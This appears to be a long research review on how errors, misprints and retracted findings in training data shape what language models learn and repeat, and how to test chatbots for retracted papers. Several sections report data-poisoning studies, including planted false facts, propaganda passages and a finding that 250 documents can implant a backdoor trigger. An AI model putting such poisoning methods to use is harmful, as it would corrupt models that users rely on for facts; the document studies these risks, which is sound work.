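The models were not simply guessing at random, although a rate of 45% is close to what guessing between two versions would produce. All five gave the same version on nine of the 59 questions, the erroneous one on three and the corrected one on six. If every model had tossed a coin on every question, all five would have agreed on only about four. The models may have learned the same texts, or the wording of some questions may have made one answer seem more natural. Gracia asked no comparable questions about passages that had never needed correcting, so the test cannot show whether errors in the published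 law made the models less accurate.

In a second test, Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Each pair appeared in both orders.

| Information given with the two versions | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the act and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, plus dates and the labels "original text" and "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

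Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. A model that always did this would score exactly 50%, so 53.4% is weak evidence that the models had learned anything about the corrections. When the passages were labeled, those four models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

The labels made the task easy because they marked which passage was the correction. Still, the result suggests that a larger model can choose the right version if a search tool keeps the date and the correction label. It doesn't show that adding the same labels to a training corpus would work, because Gracia put them only in the prompt.

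### When the corpus is closed

The developers of the five models have not published their full training data, so nobody outside those companies can check whether it contained the passages in Gracia's questions. The datasets that Gracia searched are only a substitute. To test the link more directly, Gracia used an older kind of language model trained on MultiLegalPile, a legal corpus that includes EurlexResources, and compared it with the general model from which its developers had started. This kind of model fills in hidden words, so Gracia could score each version of a passage by hiding one word at a time:

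score = sum of log p(word | all the other words in the passage)

A higher score means the model assigns the passage a higher probability. Gracia predicted that the legal model would give the erroneous version the higher score at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model would. The legal model did so in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under a second scoring method, the legal model favored the errors less often. The general model may already have learned the same texts, or one uncorrected copy of each act may have had too little effect to detect. The study does not establish that errors in these datasets caused the models' wrong answers.

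When a corpus is closed, outsiders can't count how often an error appears in it, check whether it also contains a correction, or see whether a filter removed both. If a developer announces that it has removed retracted papers, nobody else can search for the ones it missed. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data.

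Cheng and colleagues found a partial way around this. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the probability that models assigned to each version. Models tended to assign higher probability to versions from the months best represented in their training data. For models trained on RedPajama, these versions were from around mid-2019, although the corpus also contained the Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

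This method can suggest that a model learned mostly from old versions of a source, but it cannot date the model's knowledge of a single correction. The results were less consistent with only 50 articles. The method also requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many commercial chatbots do not provide. Cheng and colleagues tried it on some models with closed training data but left those results out of their main findings because they could not verify them.

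## Predicting whether a model will learn a false statement

An investigator can search a corpus for an error and count the documents with the wrong version and those with the right version. Researchers have trained models on known mixtures of true and false text to test how well such counts predict what a model learns. The counts matter a great deal, but a repeated error can have a different effect from scattered errors even when the counts are the same.

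### How training weighs two versions

Suppose that ten documents in a corpus give the dose of the invented blood pressure drug, with the same words leading up to the number. Seven have the misprinted 60 and three have the correct 40. If the model gives 60 a probability of p and 40 the rest, its average loss on these documents is

loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

If 70% of the documents in a corpus give an incorrect dose of 60 and the rest give the correct dose, a model's average loss is lowest when it assigns 60 a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the correct dose a probability of 99% would have a loss about five times as high. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus, whichever dose is correct. A chatbot that always gives the most probable answer will then answer 60 every time, although only 70% of the documents give that dose.

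The surrounding text can change this. If the three correct documents all have the word "corrected" just before the dose, the model can learn to give 40 after that word and 60 elsewhere. But a nurse who asks for the usual dose has no reason to use that word, so the model will probably still give 60.

Errors that take several forms are harder to measure. Suppose now that five documents give the correct dose and five have different misprints: 45, 50, 60, 80 and 400. A model that matches these frequencies gives 40 a probability of 50% and each misprint 10%. A researcher who compared 40 with one misprint at a time would see the correct dose win by five to one every time, and might conclude that the model favours the truth. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can add up the probabilities of all the false versions:

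share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all false versions)

The share here is 50%, which equals the proportion of correct documents. Only a higher share would be evidence that training favours true statements more than their frequency would explain.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used this measure on small models trained from scratch. The main corpus had 5,000 mathematical problems with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solutions a share of 50%. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced every error in problems of the same type. A program generated the errors, so Krestnikov could list all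 the wrong solutions it might have produced, 12 per problem on average, and add up their probabilities.

In later experiments, Krestnikov trained larger models and added a third kind of error, whose size depended on one digit in the problem. A model could learn to predict these errors from the digit.

| Errors in the corpus | Share of correct solutions, 86 million parameters | Share of correct solutions, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
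|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Error depends on one digit | Not tested | 43.1% to 44.7% |

Training gave correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors and none over errors that followed a consistent false rule. The 48.8% share is slightly below half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among problems whose solutions had equal length, it was 49.3%.

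The last row is harder to interpret. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong solution that the digit indicated, and the share was low because probability was spread over other wrong solutions. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had shifted towards the false system or had only become less certain of the right answer.

Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no advantage for the truth on the main corpus. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, did worse than the correct answers, whose share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

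When one version outnumbered the other, frequency mattered more. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one had a share of 36.1%, while frequency alone would predict 20%.

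Random errors also do less harm than consistent ones to the answers that people see, because the model assigns little probability to any single wrong answer. When it had to write out solutions, the largest of the original models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by consistently replacing names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Here too, the models did not favour the true paragraph, giving it a higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

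### The explanation that Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov first explained these results by compression. A model can store a false rule once and reuse it, but it has to memorize random errors one at a time. If training favours whatever takes the least space to store, a model should be more likely to learn correct solutions than random errors, but equally likely to learn correct solutions or a simple false rule.

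Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules in the corpus from one to two, and the correct solution beat a wrong one in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. But the share of correct solutions stayed at 48%, because the models had only divided the same amount of probability among more wrong answers.

The second experiment used false rules that required a model to store between 1 and 64 numbers. If the compression explanation were right, the correct solution should have beaten the more complicated rules by a wider margin. The correct solution's share did rise from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rules grew more complicated when it was compared only with the wrong solution in the corpus, but it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when it was compared with everything the rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew both experiments as evidence and now treats compression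 only as the idea that prompted the study.

### Why quotation errors may be easy to learn

Nobody has repeated Krestnikov's comparison with quotation errors, but the results suggest that a model is more likely to learn an error repeated in one form than errors that vary. A quotation error often spreads in one form. Hundreds of authors cited Porter and Jick's letter for the claim that addiction is rare in patients who take opioids, so a corpus of their papers contains the same false version many times. Independent misprints vary more, because a page number can be wrong in dozens of ways, and each wrong number competes with the others as well as with the right one. Once authors start copying a misprint from one another, it becomes a consistent error too.

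The comparison is loose, because a false rule in arithmetic applies to thousands of problems and a quotation error is a single statement. In both cases, though, all the false text supports one version. Greenberg's network of papers on beta amyloid has about 30 supportive citations for each critical one, so a model that matched those frequencies would give the supportive version a probability of about 97%.

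Repetition can also make a learned answer harder to override. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted facts from their training. Models tended to give the memorized answer when they were larger or when the question was about a subject that appears often in training data, although model families differed considerably.

### How many false statements it takes

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, but developers often update an existing model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which may contradict what the model already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) imitated this in *Layer of Truth* with four Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-known facts, such as what hockey players hit, and wrote a true and a false version of each in the style of news, forum posts and academic papers. They then trained the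 models on this text alone, with a set share of false versions.

When 10% of the text was false, 5% to 9% of the answers were false. At 50%, 27% to 33% of the answers were false, and at 90% or more, over 55% were. Typically, between 25% and 35% of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, about 7% to 14% were false when 10% of the text was false and 36% to 51% when 50% was, which is close to the share of false text. The models had presumably seen the true answers many times in their original training, but that did little to protect them from such concentrated repetition.

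The abstract of *Layer of Truth* overstates this result. It states that false shares of 50% to 100% change more than 55% of responses, but the results section reports that rate only for shares of 90% and above.

In a normal corpus, false statements about one subject are a tiny part of the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch on web pages mixed with passages that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. These passages made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens and shifted the models towards the favoured company. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

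That is encouraging, but the result concerns a preference between two companies, and fine-tuning may affect preferences and facts differently. The small percentages also amount to many passages. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or around ten thousand passages of about 50 tokens each.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested the effect of small amounts of medical misinformation in pretraining data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe two useful features of that study: it compared the poisoned models with matched models trained on clean data, and it used blinded clinical review to judge the harm in passages the models wrote. Reviewing written passages reflects the risk to patients more closely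 than having a model choose between two given answers, because a model can choose the right option in a test and still write something dangerous.

### Right answers and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu studied that gap by continuing to train eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matched copies on the same number of true statements. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

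The models then played a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A program asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers. The program picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the models trained on true statements.

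Part of this difference arises because one wrong answer in the game may not change the final choice. But the difference was already visible in single answers. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model answered according to the false capital on 42.4% of boards after false training and on 26.9% to 28.6% after true training. The models had learned to complete a sentence with the false fact without consistently using that fact elsewhere.

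A correct direct answer did not guarantee a correct decision either. In another experiment, two small models trained on 500 false statements per fact. When asked directly, each still favoured the true capital for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. Each model's 15 cases accounted for many of the games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one: 26 of 63 for the smaller model and 12 of 18 for the larger. The false text had reduced the true capital's lead without eliminating it, so an investigator who asks only one direct question could miss a real effect.

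### The bushfire posts

To test real misinformation, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, mixed with other text. For comparison, they trained the same model on corrected posts or neutral text.

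Each model wrote summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, models stated in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. The others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133, so a search for "183" would miss more than half of the false answers.

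The researchers then varied the number and the wording independently and found that the models had learned the number and the arson claim separately. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as arrests for arson, 58.3% of the answers repeated the arson claim. When passages gave the wrong number, 183, with the same wording, 66.7% did. When passages gave the wrong number with the correct legal wording, 41.7% of the answers repeated the number and none mentioned arson arrests.

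With further training, replies saying that 183 people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But the models wrongly put the count above a threshold of 50 or 100 more often, in 86 of 96 checks, up from 78. The false posts were not the only cause, because models trained on neutral text got 68 of the 96 checks wrong and those trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong. The experiment covers one story and three training runs per condition, and the number of arson claims varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 between runs.

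### What training on the truth repaired

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair models by training them on the true capitals. The result depended on whether the earlier false statements had replaced true ones or appeared beside them. When they had replaced true ones, the corrected models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, compared with 12.5% for random choice among eight cards. Models that had never trained on false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction training.

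Training on false statements and then true ones had damaged the models' ability to use the facts at all. They answered the yes-or-no questions almost at random. The false capitals had not persisted in these failed games, where the program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

Most of this damage did not occur when the false statements had appeared beside true ones. After correction training, the models favoured the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and chose the right card in 82.7% of games. Published errors are closer to this case, since a corpus often contains correct statements too. Continued training on unrelated text did not help. A Qwen model began 121 of 165 answers with the false capital before such training and 146 afterwards.

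### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts to find out how thoroughly a model could absorb them. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 facts included plausible ones, such as an invented decision by a golfer in 2022, and egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

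After learning the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the higher temperature in recipes and in calculations that depended on it only indirectly. The researchers then told the model that its recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the planted facts over four turns. Most of the planted facts persisted through both tests, but some egregious ones did not. A false fact placed only in the prompt was much easier to correct.

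The researchers also trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. These classified most of the planted facts as true. A stricter classifier, trained partly on planted facts in a smaller model, identified most of them as false but missed the most plausible ones.

These results seem to conflict with the card game, where false capitals seldom affected the final choice. The variety of the training text may explain much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu built their statements from fixed templates, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of documents. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about the planted fact nearly as well but used the fact much less in related tasks. A false claim restated in reviews, textbooks and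 guidelines may therefore affect a model more widely than the same sentence copied from page to page.

The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious facts needed more. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents also worked. The apparent authority of the source made little difference. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all did not noticeably change the result, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it on some tests.

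Plausibility was a better predictor. Before planting each fact, the researchers measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Asking the model to rate a fact's plausibility in words worked less well. An investigator could measure the same probability in an existing open model to estimate which source errors a later model is most likely to learn.

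Fine-tuning a model on one false fact can, as a side effect, make it easier to mislead. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real, including an invented mineral called orrenite. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, though their general knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed. Some of the firmness that Slocum and colleagues measured may therefore come from this general damage rather than from the planted fact itself.

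### Warning labels in training text

If a label could stop a model from learning a false finding, developers could keep retracted papers in a corpus and mark them as retracted. Slocum and colleagues tested a similar idea by putting a warning at the top of every planted document. The short warning said that somebody had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. The long warning also identified the false parts.

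The warnings weakened the effect of egregious claims but made little or no difference to plausible ones. The model could recognize the documents as false when asked about them, so it could interpret the warning, but training on the text still changed its answers. By contrast, labels shown in a prompt helped most of the models in Gracia's study choose the corrected passage.

The training objective may explain this. Assigning a low probability to the false sentence increases the loss, whether or not a warning comes before it. A model could learn to produce the false version only after a warning, but training would do little to encourage this unless other documents gave the true version without a warning, and none of the planted documents did.

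A real corpus may provide that contrast, because other authors write about the correct finding and some explain the retraction. Putting "RETRACTED:" in front of a paper might therefore work better than these warnings did, but this experiment gives no direct evidence that it would. One method did prevent the model from learning even plausible false claims. The researchers put the false material into conversations that began with an instruction to pretend it was true, and the model stopped using it once they removed the instruction. The instruction was less effective in ordinary documents, which make up most of a corpus of papers.

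### Applying the results to large models

None of these experiments reproduces the pretraining of a large commercial model, in which a false statement may appear a few times among trillions of tokens.

| Study | Type of training | Largest model | Amount of false text | True version in the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov | From scratch | 3.08 billion parameters | Usually half the solutions | Yes |
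| Graf and colleagues | From scratch, on web pages | 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | None added |
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 7 billion | 10% to 100% of the added text | Yes, except at 100% |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | 48 billion | 1,000 statements per capital | None added in the main test |
| Slocum and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 72 billion, plus GPT-4.1 | Usually 40,000 documents per fact | None added |

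The frequency argument should carry over best to larger models, because it follows from the objective that developers use for pretraining at any size. Krestnikov's contrast between random and consistent errors also held from 86 million to about 3 billion parameters, although on mathematical problems that only partly resemble medical or legal text. A larger model might know enough pharmacology to assign a low probability to a false dose that conflicts with the doses of similar drugs. But Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts took hold equally well or better in larger models, at least when thousands of documents supported each fact.

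The comparison is weakest on dose, because few source errors appear in 2,000 documents, let alone 40,000. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in only 22 papers by April 2025, although web copies would add to that. Using percentages instead of document counts does not solve the problem, because 0.001% of the 4.6 trillion tokens used for some OLMo 2 models is 46 million tokens, or about 90,000 documents of 500 tokens each.

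A model may learn a false statement from far fewer copies when nothing in its training data contradicts it. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Graf and colleagues, found that 250 documents were enough to teach a model a backdoor, a phrase that triggers unwanted behaviour. The number hardly depended on the size of the model or the corpus. A trigger phrase normally appears nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicts those 250 documents, whereas a vast number of correct statements contradict the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. An error about an obscure drug is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured how many documents it would take to teach a model such an error.

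Two results from real models fit this reasoning. GPT-3 completed the nonsense microscopy phrase even though its corpus can't have contained many copies, and there was no correct fact about vegetative electron microscopes to compete with it. Gracia detected no effect from uncorrected EU acts, most of which may have appeared only once in the legal model's corpus.

The order of training matters too. Most of these experiments train the model on the false text last, so no later training can weaken its effect. In ordinary development, false text is normally scattered among other pretraining documents, and the developer fine-tunes the model afterward. Graf and colleagues followed that order, and their larger models kept little of the planted preference. If facts behave like preferences, the other experiments overestimate how much of an error survives into a finished chatbot.

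Suppose the corpus has six documents that give the misprinted dose of 60 and one that gives the correct dose of 40. A model that learned from all seven in proportion would assign the correct dose a probability of about 14%. But seven documents may be too few for a model to learn either figure, in which case it would have to guess.

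## Testing whether a model repeats retracted findings

Counting documents in a corpus can only predict what a model has learned, so an investigator has to question the trained model to find out. Retracted papers are convenient for this because public lists give the date of each retraction, so the investigator can tell whether it came before the model's training data ended. Most published tests used outdated models, such as GPT-4o, so their figures don't describe current ones. Their designs are still useful, because much of the difference between their results comes from what the researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

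### Asking about a paper or about its claim

A tester can ask about a paper ("Has the journal retracted this article?") or about its finding ("Does green coffee extract reduce obesity?"). Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues ran one test of each kind in September 2024 and reported both in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search.

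One test used 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The model read each title and abstract and graded the paper 30 times under the guidelines that British universities use for research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or correction. For 73% of the papers, the average grade was between 3 (internationally excellent) and 4 (world leading).

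This shows that a user who wants an opinion on a paper can't count on a warning that it was retracted. The model may still have learned of the retractions, because nobody asked about them. It did respond to retraction notices in the prompt. The researchers accidentally submitted two notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave them average grades of 1.01 and 1.13.

For the other test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true.

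| Answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some circumstances | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two thirds of the answers were favourable. For example, the model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

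The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because the researchers asked no matching questions about claims from valid papers. A model that agreed with two thirds of all scientific-sounding statements would have produced the same result. Gracia's questions about corrected legal texts had the same weakness.

When asked each question repeatedly, the model called 38 of the 61 claims true at least once. For five of those 38, it also answered at least once that the claim was untrue or unproven. Asking each question only once would have missed these inconsistencies.

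### When a retracted paper makes a true claim

A claim in a retracted paper may still be true, since journals also retract papers for reasons such as duplicate publication or missing ethical approval. Thelwall and colleagues therefore left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations.

Some reasons for retraction leave it unclear whether a finding is false. Of the retracted papers that Gracia matched in the peS2o corpus, 22% had notices citing a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and 7% had notices citing falsified or fabricated data. Such papers give no reason to believe their claims, but the claims may still be true, because someone who invents a drug trial may well choose an effect that the drug really has. PREDIMED is a clearer case because its corrected version still supports the Mediterranean diet, so a chatbot that recommends the diet isn't repeating a false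 finding.

To score answers about a claim from a retracted paper, a tester has to decide what the remaining evidence supports. A recent systematic review that excludes the paper can help. If there is no other evidence, the right answer is that nobody knows whether the claim is true, and an unqualified "true" or "false" is wrong.

A model can also reject a claim without having learned of the retraction. GPT-4o mini questioned five of the 61 claims every time, including three about COVID-19 (on ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model doubted these three because it had seen a lot of text about the subjects or because OpenAI had added safeguards for them.

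As with the warning labels that Slocum and colleagues tested, a model might correctly identify a trial as retracted but still give its result in answer to a question about the drug. A test with questions only about the paper would miss this.

### Direct questions without search

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models, running offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. All the retractions occurred before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 papers (18%) as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

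The models had learned something about these retractions, because all three identified the same 14 papers, and by chance they would have agreed on fewer than one. They would probably do worse on ordinary retracted papers, because there is much less discussion of them for a model to learn from.

The prompt's instruction to answer from the title and abstract may have lowered the scores. Many negative answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the text, so the models may have searched the abstract for a notice instead of drawing on their training. A tester could check this by asking the same question in several ways.

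Models that correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a paper had been retracted often gave wrong details. Gemma 3 listed fabricated data among the reasons for the retraction of a superconductivity paper, but according to the notice Thelwall quotes, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. When the models named a journal, it was often the wrong one, and the volume number was almost always wrong. Asking for the reason can distinguish models that have learned about a retraction from those that guessed correctly, though a model that has learned about it could still give false details.

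For comparison, Thelwall asked about 34,070 valid articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly labelled an article retracted 28 times and correctly labelled one valid 48,803 times. They gave no usable answer to about half of the questions. Some false claims of retraction came with an invented retraction notice. One notice listed, by journal and page, three earlier papers that a mathematics article had supposedly copied from.

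Real mistakes in the articles probably do not explain these false alarms. When Thelwall asked the models whether the articles contained clear errors in their methods, all three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97% of those in every journal. Gemma 3 would therefore have scored very well on a test that used only faulty papers.

The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. Given the full texts, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers. Testing what a model has learned therefore requires removing such labels from the prompt. The one failure, by DeepSeek, shows that even a clear label doesn't always work.

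### Choosing valid papers for comparison

The false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which valid papers a test includes. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which ones journals had retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and 50 were his most cited valid papers. The other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch reported the 2025 results in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

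The fourfold difference suggests that the chatbots' answers depended partly on the author's reputation. Thelwall's models received no author names, and their false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. The prompt may also have mattered, because a request to pick out the retracted papers from a list implies that the list contains some.

A model that rejects a retracted paper may be responding to its author, journal or subject rather than to the retraction. To rule out the author as the reason, a test needs valid papers by the same person. For the journal and subject, testers could use the method Markowitz used to compare the language of fraudulent and genuine papers. Markowitz paired each fraudulent paper with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, and 98% of the pairs also matched on topic.

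Testers also need enough valid papers. If a model calls none of n valid papers retracted, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots called none of 20 valid papers retracted, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14% for each chatbot. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 valid papers with no false alarms.

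### What a flag is worth when retractions are rare

Suppose that a share b of papers are retracted, that a model detects a share d of these, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the valid ones. Then

share of flags that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 papers, a model that detects 18% of retractions, like GPT OSS, would correctly flag 36. The best available false-alarm rate is 28 in 48,831, or 0.057%, at which the model would wrongly flag 57 papers. About 39% of its flags would then be correct.

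The false-alarm rate has to be calculated from the number of answers, because the 28 false claims in the abstract of Thelwall's paper are the total for all three models. The abstract mentions them together with 34,070 articles, and dividing by that number mistakenly leads to 82 false alarms, with only 31% of the flags correct. The true figure for GPT OSS may still be lower than 39%, because it may raise more false alarms than the average of the three models. When the models read full texts, GPT OSS made 40 of the 55 false claims and DeepSeek made none.

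The figure of 200 is only an assumption, and retractions are much more common in some groups of papers than in others. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 0.035% of those citing no retracted work and 0.83% of those citing three or four retracted papers. The same model gives very different results for groups with these rates.

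| Retracted papers per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | 57 | 10% |
| 200 (assumed) | 36 | 57 | 39% |
| 830 | 149 | 57 | 72% |

An answer of "not retracted" would be very weak evidence that a paper has not been retracted. With 200 retracted papers, the model misses 164, so about 0.16% of the papers it labels "not retracted" are in fact retracted, compared with 0.20% of all papers.

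The chatbots in the Boldt test would be much less reliable at screening ordinary papers, because few of those are retracted. In a set of about 200 retracted papers and 100,000 valid ones, a chatbot that detected half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid ones would raise about 100 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. On Metze's list, where more than a third of the papers were retracted, about 70% of the flags from a chatbot with average false-alarm rates would have been correct. Testers should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, because the share of correct flags depends on the proportion of retracted papers in the test.

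### How to score silence

When a chatbot answers a question without mentioning the retracted paper, it may have excluded the paper because of the retraction, failed to find it, or used a better one. Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions drawn from 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The researchers warn that the chatbot may not have recognized the retractions in the other 16 cases, so those answers are not clear successes.

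Later accounts of this small study disagree. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT referred to retracted studies without acknowledging their status in more than 70% of prompts. The magazine, which interviewed Gu, gives exact counts, and five out of 21 is 24%, even before subtracting any answers with a warning. At least one of the two accounts must misreport the study.

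Yao and colleagues, whose team includes Gu, turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" A good answer would name the paper and warn that the journal had retracted it. Each question had only one correct paper, which made omissions easier to interpret.

| Model | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers that recognized the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
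|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table, and the text gives slightly different numbers for some of them. GPT-4o recognized about half of the retractions in this test, while the smaller GPT-4o mini mentioned none in the grading test. The two tests used different models, papers and tasks. A question about one particular study gives a chatbot a much better opportunity to mention a retraction than a request for a grade does.

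DeepSeek seldom found any real paper and invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. It also invented references for all 20 of the valid papers. Because it used only one retracted paper, a tester who counted only retracted citations would rank it as the safest of the three.

The same problem affects a score that Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes for AI systems that carry out research:

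score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

The score sensibly excludes retracted papers that a system mentions with a warning or for historical reasons. But if each of the 93 stem-cell answers counted as one supporting citation, DeepSeek would score 0.99 and GPT-4o 0.70. The score therefore needs a separate count of citations to papers that don't exist.

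The test also needs difficult questions. Chauhan points out that a system citing widely from the biomedical literature may score about 0.998 even if it never checks for retractions, because retracted papers are rare. Questions on subjects with many retractions would distinguish better between systems.

Vague warnings are also hard to score. When Metze and colleagues questioned seven of their chatbots again after three months, some replies included a warning that a paper was "worth double-checking", which none had included the first time. Metze considers such warnings useless in practice. Labenbacher and colleagues likewise scored words such as "controversial" as wrong, because a reader can't learn from them that a journal has retracted the paper. That rule is fair for measuring clear warnings, but a vague warning could still prompt an author to look up a reference. If testers recorded vague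 warnings in their own category, they could check whether chatbots give them more often for retracted papers than for valid ones.

### Tests of tools that can search

Offline tests measure what a model has learned, but most people use products that can also look things up. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on Gu's 21 papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without noting the retractions.

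Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only five of the 21. The drop is good evidence that much of the problem lay in the tool's database, where a developer can fix it without retraining a model. However, the magazine did not report whether the tool still found valid papers as well as before.

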